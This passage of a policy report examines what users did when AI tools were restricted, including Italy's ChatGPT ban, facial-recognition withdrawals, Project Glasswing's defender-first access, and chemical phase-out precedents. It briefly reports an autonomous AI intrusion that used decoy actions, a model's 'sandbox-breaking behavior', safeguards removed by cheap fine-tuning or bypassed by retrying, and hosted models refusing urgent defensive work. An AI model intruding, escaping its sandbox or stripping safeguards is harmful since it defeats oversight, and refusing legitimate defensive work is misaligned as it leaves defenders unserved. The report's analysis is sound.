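Commey's model depends on how quickly each group finds a fallback, but its rates are guesses. Attackers seldom report which tools they use, so past restrictions can't supply those rates. Those restrictions do show what programmers, police officers and other users did when an AI system disappeared or got worse. The best evidence comes from Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, because researchers could compare the people affected with similar people in other countries.

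### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, saying the company had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The authority had no replacement to offer, so this was purely a case of restricting first. The block was also useful for research because a whole country lost the tool at once. People usually choose when to adopt a new tool, which makes users hard to compare with non-users.

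*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and which records every public change. It compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days. That figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation, whose chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4 percent. Broader measures of the same users' work showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

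The same economists soon replaced that paper with a larger one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days from March 27 with the four from April 3. In simplified form, their model is

*Y* = *β* × *D* + user effect + day effect + trends,

where *Y* is 1 if a user did any productive work on GitHub that day and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 for Italian users during the ban. The coefficient *β* is therefore the change in Italy beyond what happened in the other countries. Across all users it was too small to distinguish from zero. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users resolved fewer bug reports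 and similar tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong programming answers at the time and that beginners struggled to spot the mistakes, though they allow that it may simply have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period and found that beginners did worse without ChatGPT. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it.

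| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the ban covered | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of projects started, code changes made and code changes proposed |
| All users | No clear change | 6.4% fall |
| Less experienced users | About 10% more likely to be active at first | 15.2% fall |
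| More experienced users | Fewer bug reports and tasks resolved | No clear change |

Developers also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, although that estimate is less certain. Four weeks after access returned, beginners apparently still hadn't fully recovered.

The length of the study window can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days misses slower effects, but their own weekly figures show output already about 8 percent lower in the first week, which contains the four days in which the other study found no overall change. The studies also used different measures and comparison countries, and defined beginners differently (the newer half of accounts in one, the newest quarter in the other). The longer study is the better guide to a lasting restriction, but the effect on beginners is still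 unsettled.

### What Italian users turned to

Many people looked for a way around the ban. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other European Union countries to estimate how many VPN searches Italians would have made without the ban. On Google's relative scale of 0 to 100, actual searches were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the working week. They also studied Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent.

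These figures cover all internet users in Italy, and someone who searches for a VPN may never install one. The figures show that some people evaded the ban, but not what share of ChatGPT's users did.

Researchers disagree about whether Italians could have moved to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, both well after the ban. The second account is more convincing, and it means most Italians had no close, legal substitute.

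During the ban, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. If many had switched to it, output should have fallen less in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2 percent in those projects and by 8.5 percent in others. The difference is consistent with switching, but it is small enough to be chance.

Bonabi and colleagues also tried to rule out VPNs as a serious source of error. They got similar results from the first week alone, when they assumed few people would have had time to set one up. This check is weak because VPN searches jumped on the first working day. However, VPN use would only make the measured loss too small. If nearly everyone had easily got around the ban, output would not have fallen by 6 percent over four weeks, so at least some programmers must have gone without the tool.

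### Police use of facial recognition

In June 2020, during protests over police violence in the United States, several large companies limited police access to facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its service, Rekognition, for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it, and IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition.

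After the larger companies withdrew, police could still buy facial recognition from specialist firms, which many departments already used. One of them, Clearview AI, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. That number doesn't measure how much police switched suppliers, because they had begun using Clearview before the withdrawals, but it does show that they still had ready access to the technology afterward.

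Some cities instead restricted their own police's use of facial recognition, whichever company made the software. San Francisco banned it in 2019 and Austin in 2020. Douglas MacMillan reported in the Washington Post in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. He found at least five such requests from San Francisco, none of which produced a match, and at least 13 searches for Austin. San Francisco's police department said the requests had broken the city's rules.

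These are minimum counts, since officers can ask a colleague elsewhere for help without leaving a record, but they are still small for large police forces over several years. Nobody knows how many searches the officers would have run without the bans, but the bans probably prevented most of them. When Amazon withdrew, a department could go to another supplier, whereas an officer in San Francisco had to break a rule and find someone willing to help.

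### Safer versions that some users did not want

Character.AI runs a service on which people talk with invented characters. In October 2025, after lawsuits from families who blamed it for harm to their children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced age checks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and the company launched Stories, interactive fiction in which the user chooses what happens next.

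The company therefore introduced the replacement and the restriction together. But like Purdue's crush-resistant pill, the replacement suited casual users better than people who depended on the feature being removed. A teenager who wanted company could pretend to be an adult, try another companion app or confide in a general chatbot. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many did, so the case shows how a company can time a replacement but not whether the replacement worked.

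The image generator Stable Diffusion is a more informative case because its users could refuse the safer version. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 as an open-weight model, after filtering explicit pictures out of the training data and changing the component that interprets users' requests. Many users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people and imitating named artists. Two weeks later, the company released version 2.1 with a looser training-data filter and acknowledged that the first filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people.

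Users who disliked the new versions of Stable Diffusion could keep using version 1.5, which they had already downloaded. At the end of 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images. Runway, which had published it, took down its copy in 2024, but other people kept copies online.

This evidence fits the expectation that people who want a dangerous ability are the last to give it up, though it doesn't show what share of all users stayed with the old version. The filter also annoyed people who had no interest in explicit images, which gave them a reason to stay with the riskier model. A developer that can't recall the old version has to make the new one at least as good at ordinary work.

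### The withdrawal of Fable

When Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could still use its other models, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government acted after researchers at Amazon used Fable to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that any sufficiently capable model, including its own Opus 4.8, could have found the same flaw and written code to exploit it. If so, the government's order may have moved users to other models with the same ability, though perhaps in a weaker form.

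There are no good public figures on where those users went. Commentators linked the success of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to the shutdown, but that model was new, capable and cheap, and would have gained users anyway. The restriction did not end completely when Fable came back on July 1. Some users complained that Fable now blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, and Anthropic admitted that some routine coding requests would go to Opus 4.8.

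### The defenders at Hugging Face

One group of users did explain where it went and why. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to work out what the attacker had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

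Hugging Face's team first sent this material to leading hosted models. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that the team had already started reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact.

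The fallback also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's network, an advantage over the hosted models. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own hardware before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

This single incident shows that a safeguard can block urgent defensive work and that a skilled team can find a way around the problem. It can't show how often this happens, because defenders have nothing unusual to report when hosted models do what they ask, though at least one other software team has described similar refusals during a security review of its own project. It also can't show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped, which anyone would need to know before deciding that the safeguards did more harm than good.

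Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because its staff work with open-weight models every day and have the hardware to run them. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both ran programmes that gave approved organisations access to their most capable cybersecurity models. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied to either, so we can't tell from this incident whether approved access would have solved the problem.

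### Does restriction move risk out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, generalizes from switches like these. He argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may displace risk rather than reduce it. Most countries can't train leading models themselves. If they also lose access to open-weight ones, he expects people to use AI secretly, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or move to providers outside Western regulation. In each case, officials would see less of what people do with AI.

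In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, despite export controls. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run many of them at home. DeepSeek had also produced a leading open-weight model despite the chip controls.

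These facts show that unsupervised routes exist and that some people take them, but not that restrictions sent enough people there to increase risk. The survey counts organisations, so an organisation is included even if only one employee disobeys. If 300 people at a company use a chatbot and 10 continue after the company prohibits it, the company is counted in the 69 percent even though the number of users has fallen by 97 percent.

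The smuggling figure has no comparison either. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips, which is below Barnett's lower estimate of 10,000 for training a leading model. Other smugglers no doubt escaped detection, so the total could be much larger, but we can't tell from this case alone whether the controls stopped most of the trade or hardly any. The number of public models would probably have grown without restrictions, because the models are free and useful. None of the indicators comes from a restriction on open-weight models, the policy Gomes warns against. The Italian studies come closer to the evidence he needs, because they compare a restricted country with unrestricted ones.

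Even a real loss of visibility need not mean more harm. Suppose a provider's monitoring stops a share *c* of the harmful uses of a hosted model. If the provider withdraws the model and a share *s* of all those attempted uses moves to an equally capable model that nobody monitors, harm rises only if

*s* > 1 − *c*.

If monitoring stops 30 of 100 attempted harmful uses, 70 succeed. If the system is then withdrawn, and 40 of those attempts move to where officials can't see them and all succeed, harm still falls from 70 to 40. But if monitoring had stopped 90, only 10 would have succeeded, and the same 40 would quadruple the harm. Gomes's worry is therefore strongest where monitoring of the withdrawn system was working well.

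Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is that anyone able to fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards. He cites an experiment that removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. The experiment is a good reason to control fine-tuning on hosted models but a weaker reason to leave open weights alone, because the provider of a hosted model can still inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the account.

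Gomes proposes keeping open weights available and putting the controls in hardware, using chips that can verify and report what people run on them. He accepts that older chips without these features would be a problem during the transition. He also expects restriction to work better if governments pair it with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, which would keep more people on systems where their activity can be checked. This is plausible and consistent with the cases above, but he doesn't test it. Commey points out that Gomes does not compare how attackers and defenders would fare, so we can't tell from his argument whether displacement makes the world less safe.

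### Restrictions that most people accepted

Users who evade a restriction leave evidence that journalists and researchers can find, such as a jump in VPN searches, a smuggling trial or angry forum posts, while those who do without leave almost none. Any collection of cases will therefore make substitution look more common than it is, unless someone measured total use before and after the restriction.

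Facebook's face recognition may be the clearest example of users giving up a restricted feature without switching to an alternative. It recognised people in photographs and suggested their names, and more than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned it on. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Users could still label their friends by hand. Some photo programs offered similar features, but users did not visibly rush to them, probably because few cared enough about automatic labels to move their pictures. This evidence is weaker than the Italian data because it is only the absence of a reaction, but the restriction affected far more people.

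The other cases show the same difference in motivation. Italian programmers had work to finish and Hugging Face had an intruder to trace, so they had strong reasons to look for an alternative, while Facebook's users had hardly any. Restrictions therefore look promising against Commey's opportunistic misusers, many of whom would probably stop if the next tool took real effort to set up, but much less so where a few determined people cause most of the harm, as the switch from OxyContin to heroin showed.

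## Can early access for defenders bridge the gap?

Determined attackers usually look for another tool when they lose one, so withholding a dangerous model may only delay them. A defender-first window is meant to let selected defenders use that delay to repair weaknesses while attackers have nothing comparable. This works only if the repairs are in place before attackers catch up.

### Why a dangerous capability does not stay rare

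The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability out of reach indefinitely. The best AI systems at any given time are so expensive to train that only a few companies build them, and officials can keep track of those companies. But a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year. It may take a world-class computing cluster at first and a gaming chip a couple of years later.

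Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent restriction on an AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

There is some evidence that costs are falling. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

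Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an adaptation buffer. Governments can lengthen it by delaying wide release, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Early access to a model is only one part of that preparation, much of which doesn't involve AI. Her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security.

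She doesn't claim that adaptation will always be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, so the argument doesn't rebut MIRI's case for a halt, which is mainly about losing control of AI.

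### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a window works. Suppose the selected defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate *μ*, so that they take 1/*μ* years on average. Adversaries find a fallback at a rate *λ*, and the public release comes after *τ* years. Defenders get a head start only if they finish before both the adversaries and the release. The probability of that is

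*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the window closes.

In the paper's illustrative baseline, *μ* is 2.5 and *λ* is 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year. With a six-month window, the chance of a head start is 0.725 × 0.822, or about 0.60. Adversaries finish first about 23 percent of the time, and in the remaining cases the public release arrives before either finishes.

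In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (*λ* = 4). Even with a full year, the chance is about 0.11. The table shows how doubling the length of the window or the defenders' speed changes the result in each case.

| Case | *μ* | *λ* | Window in years | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
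| Baseline, longer window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Baseline, faster defenders | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Slow defenders | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Slow defenders, longer window | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Slow defenders, doubled speed | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |

Faster work helps more than extra time in both cases. In the slow case, a second year adds almost nothing, because the adversaries need only three months on average.

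The formula treats protection as a single job, so it overstates the odds of success. If ten teams each have to repair a different program, working independently at the baseline rate, the chance that all ten finish in time is about 2 percent. An attacker may need just one unrepaired program.

The formula also suggests that early access will help defenders less in biology than in software. If a new vaccine took five years on average, *μ* would be 0.2, and even an unlimited window would give defenders only a 17 percent chance against the baseline adversary. Measures that are quicker to put in place, such as screening DNA orders, would have better odds.

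### Who got early access

OpenAI made an early attempt to use time in this way when it released GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It announced the model in February but held back the largest version because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in stages, gave some research groups early access to study misuse and detection, and released the largest one 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. Two researchers at Brown University had already published a similar model of the same size in August, so the last months of the delay held back few people who had the skill to run it. Little of the feared misuse appeared after the release, so the case is weak evidence on whether the delay protected anyone.

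Anthropic gave a narrower group access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

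When Fable 5 came out a week later, its classifiers still blocked work on exploits, so the window stayed open for the skills that worried Anthropic most, with no end date. The June shutdown then cut defenders off from Mythos 5 too.

By November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. But in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version. Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining a programme, but only inside a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs.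 This probably gives them much of the defensive benefit with less opportunity to attack others.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is open to organisations and to individuals who verify their identity. Admitting individuals can reach independent researchers whom a list of selected companies would miss, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in.

The US government has tried to organise the repair work. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, checks them, and passes the most urgent to the people who can fix them. It is also meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same code. Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury Department, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.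 Inside Privacy reports that AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. At its launch, Gold Eagle had begun accepting and ranking reports, but the White House did not say how many flaws had been fixed or how quickly.

### What defenders repaired, and how quickly

Glasswing's partners found flaws very fast, and some repaired theirs quickly too. Anthropic reports that by May 22, six weeks after the launch, it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Businesses using an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

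Progress has been much slower for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May counts of reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share of reports patched |
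|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Most of the delay comes from work that people still do. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report. A maintainer then has to write and test a patch. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

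Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover patched flaws, and most had not been patched. The November counts allow a rough estimate of the overall speed. If Anthropic had sent its reports evenly since April and maintainers repaired a constant share of the outstanding flaws, a patched share of 12 percent would put *μ* at about 0.5 a year, the same as in Commey's slow case. Against the baseline adversary, half a year of early access would then give defenders an 18 percent chance of a head start on any one flaw. The true speed is probably somewhat higher, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic may miss some patches.

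In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy" about so many flaws being found and so few fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details temporarily, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing such flaws. Meanwhile, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each report so that outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered it.

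*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found problems in the additional data Anthropic released in late August. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Eighteen flaws already had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these counts. They suggest that the early totals exaggerated the danger the programme was removing, although outside firms have confirmed that 94 percent of the findings they reviewed are real.

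### Why the open-weight lag is not the time adversaries need

Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get similar capabilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber tests, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar program functions, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from June matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The other tests require a model to carry out a long attack on a simulated network on its own. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

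Adversaries don't always have to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. They can steal a closed model's weights or buy access to a hosted model through a reseller.

The wait can also be longer because a group that downloads a model needs people who can use it and a way into the target, as well as the hardware. AISI's simulated networks had no one defending them, so a model that does well there may fail against a company with a good security team.

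The estimate also has little bearing on Mythos. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI says its results can't predict when open-weight models will match those two models. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

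Weaker models can already carry out part of an attack. In the 32-step simulation, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. Safeguards on the open-weight models hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

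These were simulations, so they don't show how often real attackers use such models or how much harm they do. AISI thinks its results support the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and use AI in defence. Organisations can start on the basics without access to Mythos.

### Who gains from the window and who is left out

A developer that chooses which defenders get early access also gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, all among Glasswing's first partners, sell security products and had months to improve them with a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. Starting with large companies still makes sense because repairing a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. But users benefit only from the repairs, and the partners' commercial advantage can grow for as long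 as their rivals lack access.

Small defenders mostly have to wait for access. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, the partners in June made up one in a thousand of that group.

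That comparison overstates how many people the programme left unprotected. A small hospital can install a Microsoft update without access to Mythos, though it needs staff with time to do it. The most exposed organisations are probably those whose own software isn't maintained by any partner. A better tool for finding flaws would only give overloaded volunteers more to fix. Help with writing and testing patches would be more useful, and many Glasswing partners already use the model for that.

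Even a finished patch may not protect anyone for some time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the project has a fix, whether or not users have installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have fixed it, but each device stays exposed until it gets the update. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger to devices without it, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, and AI makes that comparison easier.

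Defenders will also have to repeat the work with each new model. Mozilla's engineers had spent 2026 strengthening Firefox with successive versions of Claude, and each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's results, according to Help Net Security.

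## How can rules tie a restriction to the readiness of a replacement?

Anthropic set no end date for its partners' head start. A government that links a restriction to a replacement usually has to be more explicit. It can set the restriction's start date in advance, or start the restriction when the replacement passes a specified test. It also has to decide who may keep using the risky option once the restriction starts, who pays for the switch, and who must prove that the replacement is safer. Chemical regulators have been making these choices for almost forty years.

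### Sunset dates in European chemicals law

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007. For the most hazardous substances, regulators can set a "sunset date", after which nobody may use the substance without permission. A company that wants to keep using it has to apply at least 18 months before that date.

Unless the company can show that it adequately controls the risk, it has to prove that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. It submits an analysis of alternatives, which lists substances and processes that might do the same job and gives evidence on whether each would work, what it would cost and whether it would lower the risk. Committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) review the application, and makers of alternatives can comment, before the European Commission decides. Permits come up for review, typically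 after 4, 7 or 12 years, and the company has to make its case again.

The burden of proof therefore falls on the company that knows most about its own process. But that company has a reason to find fault with every alternative. If it applies on time, it can also keep using the substance until the Commission decides. Manufacturers use chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, to plate metal with chrome. Its sunset date was September 21, 2017. A group of suppliers had applied on behalf of their customers, and the Commission did not grant the permit until December 2020, so the customers could keep using the chemical for 39 months after the sunset date before the Commission ruled on whether they needed it. In April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled most of the permit but left it in effect for up to another year. The Commission then asked ECHA to draft a general restriction to replace the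 permits.

Sweden won a similar case over lead chromate pigments in paint, arguing that safer pigments were already available. The EU's General Court held in 2019 that the Commission should not have granted a permit while it still had doubts about whether alternatives were available. Since then, applicants that cannot yet use an alternative available to others have had to submit a plan for switching, with a timetable.

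REACH has still reduced the use of these substances. ECHA reported that the volume of listed substances on the European market fell by roughly 45 percent over the decade to 2021. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, and the figure doesn't show what companies used instead.

### How the Montreal Protocol moved its deadlines forward

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied on fixed dates. By 1998, rich countries had to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Many uses had no good replacement when the treaty was signed. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as the treaty approached.

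In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992, as replacements appeared, they moved the deadline up to 1996. Panels of technical experts, many of them from industry, advised on which uses could switch and when. The first deadline applied whether or not a replacement was ready, and it gave companies a reason to develop one.

Developing countries got about ten extra years to switch. A fund paid for by rich countries also covers their extra costs of switching, and has approved more than $4 billion. These terms made it easier for them to join a treaty about a problem they had done little to cause.

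The treaty exempts essential uses. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Asthma inhalers that used CFCs as a propellant met this standard for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set its own test for ending the exemption. Replacement inhalers had to contain the same drug and be about as convenient, manufacturers had to be able to supply enough of them, and the FDA had to have adequate data from patients who had used them.

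Even a demanding test of whether a replacement is ready can miss a problem if it leaves out price. The FDA approved the first CFC-free inhaler for the common asthma drug albuterol in 1996 but allowed CFC versions until the end of 2008. The new inhalers worked, but they were under patent, while the old ones had cheap generic versions. In a 2015 study of privately insured patients, Anupam Jena and colleagues found that the average out-of-pocket cost of a prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, and that patients used slightly less of the drug.

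A looser exemption, for the pesticide methyl bromide, lasted longer. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but a government could request a "critical use" exemption if losing it would significantly disrupt a market. In 2005 the United States got exemptions for more than a third of its original use, largely for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The exempted amount then shrank almost every year, to about 1 percent of original use in 2016, the last year of exemptions for these crops. The exemptions delayed the phase-out by a decade, but because growers had to justify them again each time, they did not become permanent.

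The treaty has been very successful. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally covered, and a 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Governments also had to restrict some of the replacements. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons still damage ozone, though much less, so governments set a separate schedule for phasing them out. Hydrofluorocarbons spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Governments agreed to cut those in 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty.

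### A replacement nobody had tested well enough

Bisphenol A (BPA), which can mimic the hormone oestrogen, is used in hard plastics, can linings and the coating on till receipts. Canada, the EU and the United States stopped its use in baby bottles between 2010 and 2012, and in 2016 the EU adopted a near-total ban on BPA in receipt paper, starting in January 2020. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a similar chemical that works in much the same way in the coating.

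BPS's similarity to BPA made it a convenient replacement but also gave reason to suspect it of similar harms. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 laboratory studies of BPS and a related chemical, bisphenol F. In tests that compared them directly with BPA, BPS had on average about a third of BPA's oestrogen-like potency and bisphenol F had about the same potency, though results varied widely between tests. Potency in a laboratory dish is not the same as harm to people, so we can't infer from these ratios how much the switch reduced harm, if at all.

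The review came out five years before the ban on BPA in receipt paper took effect. Officials had enough warning to ask ECHA to monitor the switch to BPS, but the rule restricted only BPA. In January 2023, the EU formally listed BPS as a substance of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones. Toxicologists call replacing one harmful chemical with another a regrettable substitution.

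The EU later wrote a broader rule. The Commission's December 2024 ban on BPA in materials that touch food also covered other bisphenols that regulators had classified as hazardous in specified ways. This rules out some of the easiest bad substitutes, but only after someone has tested and classified them. A rule could instead require a company to show that its replacement is safer before the company gets credit for switching. That would delay some good replacements, because testing for long-term effects takes years.

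### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applied its prohibitions first. Bans on practices such as social scoring, in which people get worse treatment because of unrelated behaviour, took effect in February 2025 and did not depend on a safer alternative being available. The Act allows AI in hiring, education and other high-risk areas, but imposes duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For these systems, the safer alternative is a version that meets the duties, and companies need technical standards to know in detail how to meet them.

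The standards were late, and many national governments were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, with final dates that would apply even if these never arrived. Legislators dropped the readiness test and set fixed dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

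| Rule | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
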